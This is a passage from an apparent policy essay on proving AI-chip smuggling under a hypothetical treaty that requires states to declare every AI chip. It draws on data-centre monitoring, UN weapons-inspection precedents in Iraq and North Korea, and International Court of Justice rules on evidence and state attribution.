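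DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model, presumably the one the official meant, on 24 April 2026. The company said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used them in some of the training. In a transcript leaked in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors at a private meeting that the company's allocation was about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to some 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. Cunningham calculates that this many chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's current users and do much of the refining after the main training run, but he doesn't think this establishes which chips DeepSeek used for the main run.

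The Huawei evidence doesn't refute the allegation, and doubts about that evidence wouldn't prove it. DeepSeek trained two earlier models, V3 and R1, on H800s that it bought while they were still legal. Evidence that it used Nvidia chips for V4 would leave open whether they were banned Blackwells, older H800s or machines rented abroad. An accusing state would need something specific to a Blackwell, such as a serial number or an error log showing the chip model.

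### Signs that a data centre is running

Purchase records normally stop at delivery, so evidence of installation has to come from the building and the people who work in it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how much of this evidence analysts can see from outside. It covers a data centre, also in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips.

Analysts followed the site through satellite images. In March 2026, one building had cooling towers, but analysts didn't count it as fully running because no vapour was visible above the towers and a crane still stood over the roof. By 12 May, they no longer saw the crane as a reason not to count it. Coloured streaks on the cooling fans showed that they were turning, since a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and a moving blade shifts in between. Cars were also parked in front. For another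 building, analysts used a local government notice of a completion filing and allowed three more months for installing the servers.

Epoch AI estimates from the cooling equipment that the site supplies 170 megawatts to its computers. It needs other sources, including company disclosures, to identify the chips as Huawei's. The same power could run roughly 130,000 H100s, at about 1.3 kilowatts each including a share of the server's power, so a wrong guess about the chip would make the compute estimate wrong by more than half.

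Smuggled clusters can also be too small to stand out. At 1.3 kilowatts each, 14,500 H100s would draw about 19 megawatts, less than half the power of the first Horinger building. They could occupy a few halls of a data centre that also served ordinary customers. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about a gigawatt planned for Ulanqab, with partial operation possible from late 2027. Images of its construction would give no evidence of where DeepSeek trained a model in 2026.

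| Evidence | What it could help to show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use and grid connection | The approximate size of the cluster and when it started | Ordinary servers, or Huawei chips |
| Cooling equipment, vapour and moving fans | Machines are running in that building | The same |
| Orders for fast switches and cables | The buyer meant to join the chips into one cluster | Replacements for a declared cluster |
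| Requests for spare parts or repairs | Someone is using a particular model of server | A reseller testing its stock |
| Staff accounts, job advertisements and shift records | Who operates the machines, and perhaps which chips they are | Staff who work on a different site |
| A newly released model | The developer had access to a certain amount of compute | Rented machines abroad |

Networking orders could help distinguish one large cluster from many small ones. An H100 server built for training normally has one fast network connection per chip, so joining 1,800 servers would take some 14,500 links, not counting those between switches. If 58 companies had 250 chips each instead, they would place many small orders at different times. But Chinese suppliers also sell network equipment, and their records would be inside the accused state.

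Some of the best evidence may come from the transit country. Grunewald and Fist suggest that signs of a cloud company acting as a front could include no maintenance requests, unusually low electricity use or no customers. If the company's power use collapsed in the month that a hall in Inner Mongolia began to draw 19 megawatts, the timing would connect the two sites better than either reading alone. The match would be more convincing if a known number of servers had left the first site and the second had ordered network links for the same number.

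Staff can answer questions that remote observation can't. A technician who replaced failed parts would know whether the boards came from Nvidia or Huawei, and an engineer on the training team might know how many chips the run used. Neither would necessarily know how the company got the machines, so their testimony would be most useful alongside the seller's serial numbers, which could show that a server the technician repaired was one that had supposedly stayed in Malaysia.

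## When weapons inspectors relied on import records

Governments and inspectors have used purchase records to argue that a state was hiding a weapons programme. In 1995, UN inspectors correctly inferred from Iraq's purchases of bacterial growth media that it was hiding one. In 2003, claims that Iraq was trying to buy centrifuge parts and uranium proved wrong. North Korea's purchases of aluminium tubes led to a dispute over whether it was enriching uranium, which lasted until the country showed visitors an enrichment plant in 2010.

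### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth media

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. Iraq insisted it had never made biological weapons and admitted only to a research project in which ten people wrote ten papers between 1986 and 1990.

UNSCOM tested this claim against Iraq's imports of growth media, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria. Hospitals need small amounts to diagnose infections, but a weapons plant needs tonnes to produce anthrax. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* of 10 April 1995, an Iraqi state import agency bought nearly 39 tonnes in 1988. Iraq acknowledged buying very large quantities but claimed they were for hospital laboratories and that the excess was a one-off mistake.

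By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of growth media a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted them at least 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years. Hospitals buy media in packs of a kilogram or less because it spoils soon after opening, but Iraq's came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The agency had chosen only a few types, which suited the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism and didn't include those that hospitals used most. The health ministry had kept ordering its usual small quantities through its own import office. A clerk's mistake is unlikely to explain both the drums and the choice of types, though it might explain the tonnage.

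Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the growth media still in storage. Iraq said that hospitals had received the other 17 tonnes and that rioters had destroyed it after the war, along with the paperwork. At the declared rate of use, 17 tonnes would have supplied the whole country for 85 years, and by Iraq's account it had gone only to regions that later had riots. Nobody resupplied the hospitals afterwards, although the country still had plenty. Iraq produced papers recording some of the deliveries, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

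In that report, UNSCOM doesn't attribute the 39-tonne figure to suppliers, but it had asked foreign governments for help. According to the Federation of American Scientists, UNSCOM spent part of autumn 1994 trying to match what Iraq had acquired with what it could account for, using inspections, talks and information from other governments. Wright (1995) reported in the Los Angeles Times that Iraq gave its hospital story when UN officials confronted it with intelligence data. A potential supplier did confirm that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains particularly suited to weapons, though Iraq flatly denied it. Iraq had also named the wrong site and organisation on an end-user certificate for a fermenter, a tank for growing bacteria.

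Even with all this, UNSCOM concluded in April only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of its purchases to make biological agents. A second United Nations report, in June, added that governments had since provided more documents supporting that conclusion. Iraq wanted the Security Council to lift sanctions, so it had a reason to settle the matter. On 1 July it admitted producing biological agents for an offensive programme, but denied putting them into weapons. A general who had run the weapons programmes left for Jordan on 7 August. Ten days later Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, according to a United Nations report of October 1995.

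The import records had therefore led UNSCOM to the right conclusion about production before the general left, but they couldn't have shown that Iraq had filled any bombs. Iraq's admissions weren't fully reliable either. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted its July account of how much growth media it had used to make the missing 17 tonnes seem accounted for. A state that knows what inspectors have found may tailor its admissions to match.

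An account can match import records and still be false. Iraq had imported 819 Scud missiles, and by April 1995 UNSCOM believed that all of them were accounted for. But Iraq claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles on its own in 1991, when the true number was 83. It had inflated the figure to hide that it was making its own engines. A state with undeclared AI chips could likewise overstate how many it had scrapped and keep using the ones it had falsely reported.

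### Rocket tubes and forged letters

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 after four years away. By then Iraq had tried to buy large quantities of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres in diameter. The CIA argued that the tubes were for thousands of gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium used in bombs. Iraq said it wanted them to make copies of a foreign rocket.

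The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for compliance with international agreements, assembled a team of centrifuge specialists to test the two explanations and find out why Iraq had repeatedly changed the tubes' tolerances (the permitted variation in their dimensions). According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, a report to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, Iraq provided design documents, procurement records, committee minutes and samples. Engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Their copies worked badly, the project stalled, and each committee that tried to revive it changed the specification.

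The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. The most useful records came from Iraq, which had a strong motive to deceive. But minutes of failed rocket projects over many years are harder to invent than a single contract, and inspectors could compare them with the samples and the engineers' accounts.

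Iraq had made many of these purchases in breach of UN sanctions, so it had a reason to hide them whatever the tubes were for, and its secrecy was weak evidence of a nuclear programme. Chip smugglers likewise hide shipments to evade American law. A false label on a server therefore doesn't show that the Chinese government knew about the shipment, let alone that it planned to leave the chips out of a declaration.

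Centrifuges also need magnets, so inspectors traced the ones Iraq had bought. They found the magnets in missile guidance systems, industrial machinery, electricity meters and field telephones, and judged that none of the declared designs would work directly in a centrifuge.

Several states had given the IAEA documents pointing to an agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. Both governments denied it. Iraq suggested that the story began when one of its officials visited Niger and other African countries in February 1999. The IAEA obtained genuine correspondence from the government of Niger and compared its format, contents and signatures with those of the disputed documents. It concluded that the documents were not authentic, and outside experts agreed.

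The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), written four days after the IAEA's report, does not dispute this finding. The United States had received the papers from a foreign government and, when it passed them on, had expressed concern about whether they were true. The reports of recent uranium sales rested on these papers, so an analyst who counted each state repeating the claim as a separate source would have overestimated the evidence. American-led forces invaded Iraq 13 days after the IAEA's report, and the search teams that followed found no revived nuclear weapons programme.

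### North Korea's tubes

In November 2002, during the argument over Iraq's tubes, the CIA told Congress that it had "clear evidence" that North Korea had begun building a centrifuge plant. It estimated that the plant could produce enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. In *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant*, the physicist David Albright (2007) concluded from interviews with officials in four countries that the most important evidence was North Korea's attempts, some successful, to buy thousands of aluminium tubes from Germany and Russia.

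In April 2003, after German intelligence alerted the French authorities, a French freighter carrying 214 tubes for North Korea was stopped at the Egyptian port of Damietta. DW's *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (2003) reports that the shippers had declared the tubes as goods for the Chinese aeronautics industry. German prosecutors charged Hans-Werner Truppel, the head of the company Optronic, and two employees of a Hamburg shipping firm. Truppel's lawyers claimed entrapment because the authorities had at first approved the shipment, but the court dismissed the claim. A conviction for breaching export rules would establish an illegal sale and perhaps the buyer's intentions, but not that North Korea had a plant.

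The full German order was apparently much larger than 214 tubes. AFP's *NKorea Obtains Aluminium Pipes From Russia For Uranium Program* (2005) relays a Japanese newspaper's report, based on former American officials, that North Korea had obtained 150 tons from Russia and sought 200 tons from Germany. If the 214 tubes had been the whole German order, each would have weighed almost a ton. As in the Houston chip case, the amount a buyer wanted is not reliable evidence of the amount it received.

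Albright accepted that the tubes matched the outer casing of the P-2, a centrifuge design used in Pakistan, and that North Korea had probably acquired about 20 centrifuges from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. But casings are easy to buy. A plant also needs parts that are much harder to find, and he saw no evidence that North Korea had bought those in large numbers. It might have stored the tubes, abandoned its plans, or bought the tubes for another country, as one European intelligence agency had believed at the time. He thought a large plant probably did not exist.

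American intelligence agencies had become more cautious too. In August 2007 they had high confidence that North Korea had tried to acquire the ability to enrich uranium, but did not know how much progress it had made, according to the Belfer Center's *Assessing North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities*. That December, American scientists were reported to have found traces of enriched uranium on tubing samples that North Korea had provided, according to OODA Loop's (2007) summary of a Washington Post story. The traces undermined North Korea's denials but could have come from Khan's equipment, so they didn't settle whether North Korea had its own enrichment plant.

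*A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes a uranium enrichment plant that North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker on 12 November 2010. During his six previous visits to the country, officials had denied enriching any uranium. He saw two halls that, according to his guides, held 2,000 centrifuges with aluminium-alloy casings. At the capacity they claimed, the plant could have been reconfigured to make up to 40 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium a year, though Hecker couldn't confirm that it was running. His hosts said that they had started building in April 2009, inside a former fuel factory that he had walked through in February 2008. Outside analysts had missed the conversion even though it was in the middle of North Korea's best-known nuclear site.

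The tubes had pointed to a real interest in enrichment, but a plant begun in 2009 doesn't support the CIA's forecast of one in operation by mid-decade. Albright was right that tubes alone couldn't prove a large plant, but the lack of evidence of other purchases was a poor reason to expect that no such plant would appear. North Korea may have made the sensitive parts itself or bought them unnoticed. The speed of construction also suggests that its engineers had practised somewhere else, and Hecker was most concerned about a second, hidden plant. In September 2024 North Korea published photographs that appear to show an undeclared plant at Kangsong, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Facilities*.

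### Tracing parts by serial number

Investigators can learn more from having a finished part than from an order for raw tubes. A UN Panel of Experts began helping to monitor the sanctions on North Korea in 2009. When South Korea recovered debris from a rocket launched in December 2012, the panel looked for foreign components in it. To trace a component, investigators start with the maker's name, the model and any serial or batch number. They ask the manufacturer who bought the part, then ask each buyer for its invoice and the name of the next buyer, until they reach a company that dealt with North Korea or one that won't answer.

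The panel had no power to compel a company to reply. Many components also carry only a batch number, which may lead to a distributor with hundreds of customers. AI chips are easier to trace because each has its own number. An investigator who found an H200 in a Chinese repair shop could identify its first buyer in a day, but would learn little about how many other chips that buyer had sent to China.

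The method also depends on recovering an object, and nobody recovers debris from an enrichment plant or a data centre. Heinonen (2020), a study of North Korea's enrichment programme, notes that UN reports reviewed the programme in 2012 and 2013. Later reports used commercial satellite images to monitor the main nuclear sites but contained nothing tangible about North Korea's progress in acquiring equipment. Heinonen thinks that North Korea probably relied increasingly on its own industry. Import records become less informative as a state learns to make the goods itself, and China already makes AI chips.

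The panel ended for political rather than technical reasons. The Security Council had to renew its mandate regularly, and on 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal while China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. Eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, later formed their own monitoring team. It can trace parts in the same way, but North Korea and its partners can dismiss it as partisan. A similar panel for AI chips would be vulnerable if it needed the Council's approval, because the United States and China both have a veto.

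### How AI chips differ

UNSCOM's case over the growth media had four strengths. Iraq had bought far more than any innocent use required, outsiders held some of the records, inspectors could test the documents, and they could visit the sites. Each of the other cases lacked at least one of these.

| Episode | Purchase beyond any innocent need? | Records from outsiders? | Papers genuine? | Access to sites? |
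|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's growth media | Yes, about 195 years of hospital use | Yes, from governments and a potential supplier | Iraq admitted "recreating" delivery papers | Yes |
| Iraq's tubes | No, its rocket project explained them | Few; the main files were Iraqi | Yes, supported by samples and interviews | Yes |
| Niger uranium | No purchase established | Letters from Niger exposed the forgery | No | Yes |
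| North Korea's tubes | Unclear, since a small programme or resale was possible | Yes, from the German case | False destination, according to prosecutors | None at the plant until the 2010 tour |

Comparing imports with civilian need would work poorly for AI chips. The roughly 14,500 chips in the alleged Super Micro shipments are about 1.6 per cent of the nearly 900,000 that the US government has approved for sale to Chinese companies. The same percentage excess over the 200 kilograms of media that Iraq's hospitals needed would have been about 3 kilograms, which nobody would have noticed.

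Investigators can still compare a single buyer's purchases with its apparent needs. They can ask why a property company that does no property business needs 400 A100s, as in the Tampa case, or why a university department has bought enough servers to train a large language model. Networking orders could be the same kind of evidence as UNSCOM's drums, since a company that claims to rent out individual machines has no need to connect 2,000 of them. These comparisons can identify a suspicious buyer, but they can't produce a national total.

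A duty to declare chips would remove one problem that UNSCOM faced, which was having to infer a banned use from growth media that was legal to own. Having undeclared chips would be a breach whatever they were used for. An H200 is also an AI chip whoever buys it, whereas a metal tube can become part of a rocket or a centrifuge. But because there is civilian demand for chips, the accused state could still offer innocent explanations for the payments and shipments. If the treaty restricted only large training runs, the accuser would also have to prove how the chips were used, as UNSCOM had to do with growth media.

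An accuser would start with an advantage over UNSCOM in getting supplier records. Iraq bought from companies in many countries, and UNSCOM was still waiting for some governments to answer its questions in January 1999, according to a later United Nations report. Nvidia designs most of the chips that matter here, so its files could cover them. But as with the dollar payment records, critics could object that Washington had chosen what to share. If several governments accused DeepSeek of using smuggled chips, it would also matter whether each had its own evidence, as the Niger papers show.

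Supplier records can also miss a great deal. In August 1995, after four years of inspections and repeated questions to governments, UNSCOM obtained documents showing that Iraq's main chemical weapons establishment had made at least $100 million of purchases that Iraq had never declared. A seller's records of a smuggled server are likely to be complete only up to the sale to the first false buyer.

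The Niger case shows that someone may forge evidence against the accused state. The smugglers in the American cases allegedly faked papers to make illegal shipments look innocent. Someone who wanted to start a dispute could just as easily forge a contract in which a Chinese ministry ordered 10,000 B200s. The IAEA's test would help here. Investigators could compare the letterhead and signatures with those on genuine ministry letters, though the ministry might refuse to provide any. They could also check the manufacturer's records for the order. If the contract listed serial numbers that Nvidia had never issued, or had assigned to a customer in Texas whose servers were still there, investigators could reject it even if the signatures looked genuine.

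Access let inspectors in Iraq settle accusations either way. They could count the drums, and they could read the rocket committee's minutes, which cleared Iraq of one accusation. Without a right to enter, a dispute about chips would look more like the one over North Korea, where analysts argued for years about what the same purchases meant. A guided tour wouldn't end it. If DeepSeek showed visitors a hall of 16,000 Huawei chips, they wouldn't learn whether it had Nvidia servers in another province. Treaty inspection rights might let visitors choose where to go, but they would still need to know which province to search.

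Even the successful case was slow. Iraq bought the growth media in 1988 and did not admit what they were for until 1995, and North Korea showed its plant eight years after the CIA's warning. By the estimate given earlier, 14,500 H100s could complete the whole development programme for the Chinese model Kimi K3 in about nine months. If an accuser needed seven years to prove its case, the chips' owner might have trained the model and replaced the chips long before the accuser had an accurate history of them.

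## How an international court would weigh the file

The inspectors in Iraq reported to the Security Council, whose members could act on a strong suspicion if enough of them agreed, but judges would want proof. Suppose a treaty requires each state to declare every AI chip on its territory, and one state takes another to court with a file like those in the smuggling cases.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Member states would look for hidden chips through mandatory reporting, supply-chain tracking, intelligence and challenge inspections. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one unmonitored room would exceed the limit, so an accuser wouldn't have to prove that 14,500 chips had arrived to show a violation.

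### Who could hear the case

The quickest forum would probably be a body that the treaty created. In the proposal by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. If one accused the other before any other country had joined, the council would presumably split one to one.

Arbitrators chosen by the two states could hear evidence in private, which would suit a manufacturer that doesn't want to publish its customer list. But a state can refuse to take part, as China did when the Philippines brought an arbitration over the South China Sea. The arbitrators ruled against China in 2016 anyway, and China rejected the decision.

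The International Court of Justice is the United Nations' court for disputes between states. It can hear a case only if both states have consented, whether for that one dispute, through a clause in a treaty, or by a general declaration. Neither the United States nor China has a general declaration in force, so the chip treaty would need a clause sending disputes to the Court.

Such a clause also limits what the judges may decide. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003 (reproduced on WorldCourts), the Court took its jurisdiction from a 1955 treaty between the United States and Iran, and stressed that this jurisdiction extended only as far as the parties had consented. Judges in a chip case could rule on whether a declaration was complete, but would have no reason to rule on whether a smuggler had broken American export law.

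An accused state that refused to take part wouldn't lose automatically. When the United States withdrew from the case Nicaragua brought against it in the 1980s, the International Court of Justice still had to satisfy itself that Nicaragua's claims were well founded. The judges questioned Nicaragua's witnesses at length because no American lawyer was there to cross-examine them. If the losing state ignores a judgment, the winner can ask the Security Council to enforce it, but the United States and China can each veto that.

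### The burden and standard of proof

The accusing state loses if it can't prove its case, even if the accused state has no better explanation. In October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. The United States blamed Iran and destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. To justify this as self-defence, it had to prove that Iran had fired the missile. Iran suggested that Iraq, then at war with Iran, had fired it.

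The judges in the Oil Platforms case asked only whether the United States had proved its claim, not who the likelier culprit was, and they decided that it hadn't. American forces had recovered no fragments of the missile, and the satellite pictures of the alleged launch sites weren't clear enough. A Kuwaiti officer had seen a missile pass overhead, but he gave his statement ten years later. The missile's bearing appeared in the English version of the statement but not in the Arabic.

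Company-1's dummy servers would be insufficient proof for the same reason. Judges who followed Oil Platforms would still ask for evidence that the real machines had arrived in China.

The International Court of Justice has never fixed a single standard of proof. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), it held that a state making charges of exceptional gravity must support them with "fully conclusive" evidence. It applied the same standard to whether such acts were attributable to Serbia. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. Bills, in a Lund University thesis on the Court's practice, also contrasts the conclusive proof that judges want for grave allegations with a more flexible approach in other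 cases.

Leaving chips out of a declaration is a far less serious charge than genocide, so judges might accept strong but imperfect evidence that a declaration was incomplete. They would probably demand much more if the accuser also claimed that the other government had secretly bought the chips for a weapons programme. Governments might be tempted to add that claim because it attracts more attention, but they would do well to leave it out, since it could give the accused state an easy partial victory.

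### Reasoning from outside the border

The best precedent for an accuser is the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in the *Corfu Channel Case*. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain said 44 people died. Albania denied laying the mines or knowing about them, and Britain couldn't search Albanian files.

Britain's first theory was that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's agreement. A former Yugoslav naval officer, Karel Kovacic, testified that he had seen crews load mines onto two ships, which left port a few days before the explosions. The Court found this insufficient and treated what others had told him only as allegation. Britain also argued that Yugoslavia was Albania's ally and the only neighbouring state with mines of that type. The judges held that these points would lead to "no firm conclusion" even if Britain proved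 them. The same would apply to an argument that a Chinese laboratory must have smuggled chips because its model is good and the government supports its work.

Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them, and the Court agreed. It held that because a state's control of its territory keeps the accuser from getting direct evidence, the accuser may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences "leave no room for reasonable doubt". That control doesn't prove that the state knows what happens there, and it doesn't shift the burden of proof.

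The Court sent naval experts to the Albanian coast to test whether lookouts there would have noticed the minelaying. On a moonless night in January 1949, they ran a blacked-out motor ship past a lookout point, where observers could see it from 570 metres away and hear its engine from 1,800 metres. The nearest mine had been 500 metres from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. Albania also watched the strait closely. When it learned of the minefield, it protested about the British ships clearing the mines but not about the mines themselves, and it opened no inquiry. By eleven votes to five, the Court held Albania responsible for the explosions because Albania had known of the danger and had not warned the ships.

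A chip case could use the same reasoning. A hall that draws 19 megawatts is hard to overlook, because a utility has to connect and bill it, and in China the main grid companies belong to the state. The utility's records would show that the government could have known about a large data centre, but not that it knew what chips were inside. The accuser would need other evidence of that, such as an import entry or a licence application. The accused state could also refuse to admit experts. In the Nicaragua case the Court decided against an on-site inquiry, partly because the inquiry might have had to visit a state that wasn't taking part in the case.

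The British navy had swept the mines without Albania's consent, arguing that it needed to secure them as evidence. The Court held that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty but still relied on what it had found. Similarly, if American hackers stole an inventory from a data centre, judges might condemn the theft but still consider the inventory. They would have more reason to doubt it, because an accused state would question who had written it, whereas Albania never denied that the minefield existed.

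### Documents the other side won't produce

The Court can ask a state for documents and formally record a refusal. It has been reluctant to go further and draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as a sign that the document is damaging.

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice asked Britain for naval orders that might have shown whether its warships were spying on Albania's coastal defences. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and the Court wouldn't draw any conclusion from the refusal beyond what the ships' behaviour supported. In the Bosnian case, Serbia had blacked out parts of the minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, and Bosnia asked the Court to order the full text. The judges declined because Bosnia had extensive evidence from other sources. They said only that they had noted Bosnia's suggestion that they could draw their own conclusions.

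If China refused to release a data centre's inventory, judges probably wouldn't presume that it listed smuggled H100s. A failure to act can count for more than a withheld document. Albania's failure to investigate the mines counted against it because a government that had really been surprised by them would probably have wanted to know who laid them, and judges could infer this without guessing what was in a secret file.

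### The records one by one

The Court has few rules that exclude evidence, so most disputes are about weight. In its 2005 judgment in the Armed Activities case, between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, it said it treats with caution material prepared for the case or coming from a single source. It favours evidence recorded at the time by people with direct knowledge, and reliable evidence in which someone admits facts unfavourable to his own state. It also gave special attention to testimony from a Ugandan judicial inquiry, where judges had cross-examined the people involved.

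A customs filing does fairly well by these standards, because it was made at the time and for another purpose. But the exporter supplies the description, which can be false, as with the "adapters" in Houston. For proof of arrival, the judges would give more weight to a transit state's export entry if a carrier's delivery record matched it. An import entry from the accused state would be stronger still, because it would come close to an admission.

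Records from a transit state that isn't a party to the case can be hard to use as evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, Yugoslavia let Albania submit some of its documents. The Court accepted them with reservations because Yugoslavia was absent, and never decided what they were worth. It also refused to accept a photographic copy of an extract from another document unless it received the complete original. A spreadsheet of selected Malaysian customs entries would invite both objections. A Malaysian customs officer who brought the complete records to The Hague could largely answer them.

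Banks normally have no stake in the dispute, so judges would probably accept their transfer records as proof of who paid. But judges couldn't infer from a private company's payment that the chips had arrived, or that a ministry was the real customer.

Serial numbers can be the best evidence in the file, but it matters which object they came from. In April 1988 the American warship Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine in the Persian Gulf. Searchers found other mines nearby whose serial numbers matched those of Iranian mines, including some aboard a captured Iranian ship. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Iran and Iraq were both laying mines at the time, and the numbers came from neighbouring mines, presumably because the one that damaged the ship had exploded.

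In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice considered whether Iran had laid the mine that struck a US warship. Mines found nearby had serial numbers matching other Iranian mines, which the court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" evidence. A chip that inspectors find in Shenzhen is better evidence, because they can read that chip's own serial number. For the other chips in the same order, judges might well find the evidence highly suggestive and ask for delivery records.

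An international court would probably admit a chat message even if an American court had excluded it as hearsay. The judges would then ask how the writer knew what he wrote. If he had handed over the servers in Shenzhen himself, his message would be a direct account. If he was repeating what a broker had told him, the International Court of Justice would give it little weight, as it did Kovacic's second-hand information. A smuggler's confession isn't an admission by China, because he doesn't speak for its government.

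In the Bosnian case, the Court was also willing to give "a certain weight" to facts that defendants had agreed when pleading guilty before the war-crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia, but it held that the mere inclusion of a charge in an indictment has no weight in general. Sun's plea would therefore carry some weight, and Liaw's indictment almost none. But the Yugoslav tribunal belonged to the United Nations. A plea in New York would come from a court of the accusing state, after a bargain with that state's prosecutors, so other states' judges would probably treat it more cautiously.

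Intelligence estimates carry the least weight unless the accuser reveals the evidence behind them. When the United States accused Nicaragua of sending arms to rebels in El Salvador, it withheld details to protect its sources. The International Court of Justice (1986) said it could not assess evidence it had not seen. The American secretary of state had sworn that there was "abundant evidence", but the judges treated ministers' statements with great reserve unless they were unfavourable to the minister's own state.

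Under the same judgment, most of the public case against DeepSeek would carry little weight. Judges would treat the Reuters report of an anonymous official's claim as, at most, support for other evidence, and would give no extra weight to newspapers that repeated it. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents might help them judge whether a large hidden stock was plausible, but it is an opinion about a probability, which the Court doesn't accept as proof on its own.

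An accuser's past statements can also weaken its case. In September 1980 the American government certified that Nicaragua wasn't supporting violence abroad. The judges cited this when they doubted that arms had flowed continuously from July 1979. An accused state could likewise use any past American assurance that export controls were working.

### How the accused state would answer

A claim of forgery is serious if the accused state can say which documents are false and why. In the 1990s Bahrain challenged the authenticity of 82 documents that Qatar had filed in a territorial dispute, and Qatar eventually stopped relying on them. In a chip case, the accused state could point out that the manufacturer is in the accusing state and has the full list of serial numbers. Anyone with that list could type 300 genuine numbers into a fake data-centre log. To answer this, the accuser would need a physical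 chip, or a copy of the log from someone who had never had access to the list.

The accused state might accept that the chips had arrived but claim that they had since broken or left the country. Breakage can't explain much at the removal rate of 0.45 per cent a year mentioned earlier. Resale abroad is more plausible, and the accuser could hardly prove that it never happened. In the Diallo case of 2010, between Guinea and the Congo, the Court accepted that a party can't always be expected to prove a negative, especially when the other side's authorities would have the relevant records. Judges could reasonably expect the accused state to produce an export entry or an invoice for the resale. A resale within the country wouldn't help it, since the duty to declare would still apply.

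An accused state would also say that the United States wants to hold back a rival and sell more American chips. That may be true, but it wouldn't make a delivery receipt weaker evidence. In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that an additional political motive wouldn't deprive the United States of a valid legal claim, but that it called for special caution. The accuser could address that concern by relying on records that had never passed through its own agencies, such as those of a Singapore carrier or a Malaysian bank.

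The accused government's hardest defence to rebut is that private smugglers brought in the chips without its knowledge. In the Nicaragua case, the Court found that arms had crossed Nicaragua on their way to El Salvador between July 1979 and early 1981, but it wasn't satisfied that the government was responsible. Smugglers were known to work in the area, and the borders ran through jungle and mountains. The judges said that if the United States, Honduras and El Salvador together couldn't stop the traffic, it would be unreasonable to expect more of Nicaragua.

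An accused state could make the same point about the Houston case, in which American customs for two months let "adapters" leave New York, and ask why its own officers should have recognised them. But somebody has to house, power and repair servers after they arrive, so a claim of ignorance that is believable on the day of arrival becomes less believable after two years.

The accuser could further strengthen its case by handing over the address and serial numbers before suing. The United States had refused to give Nicaragua the details it needed to stop the arms, which made it harder to blame Nicaragua for not acting. Earlier, Nicaragua had closed an airstrip soon after an American complaint, and the judges took the prompt closure as a strong indication that smugglers had been using the airstrip. If a data centre shut down a week after a complaint, judges might similarly conclude that it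 had held the chips. They couldn't conclude from the timing alone that the government had bought them.

### Attribution and the duty to declare

International law treats the acts of a state's organs, such as its ministries and armed forces, as acts of the state, even if an official disobeys orders. A company's acts also count as the state's when the company uses governmental powers or acts on the state's instructions or under its control. Otherwise a private company's conduct is its own, normally even if the state owns shares in it.

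The test for control is strict. The International Court of Justice held that American support for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, didn't make their acts American acts. The United States was responsible only for its own conduct towards them. In the Bosnian case, the court found that Bosnia hadn't proved Serbia had effective control over the operations in which the killings took place. Subsidies to a Chinese cloud company would fall well short of effective control.

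A treaty that banned only government purchases would be very hard to enforce with records like those in the smuggling cases, where the publicly known payers are companies. A government could rent time on chips that a private firm had bought, and an accuser would have to prove that officials had directed the purchase.

A duty to declare everything on the state's territory avoids most of this, because the breach is an incomplete declaration filed by a government ministry. The accuser would have to show that the chips were in the country and missing from the list, but not who had bought them. The accused state's best defence would depend on the treaty's wording. If the state had promised a complete list, an honest mistake would still be a breach. If it had promised only reasonable efforts to find the chips, it could argue that a company had deceived it, and the accuser would have to show that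 officials knew about the chips or hadn't looked for them.

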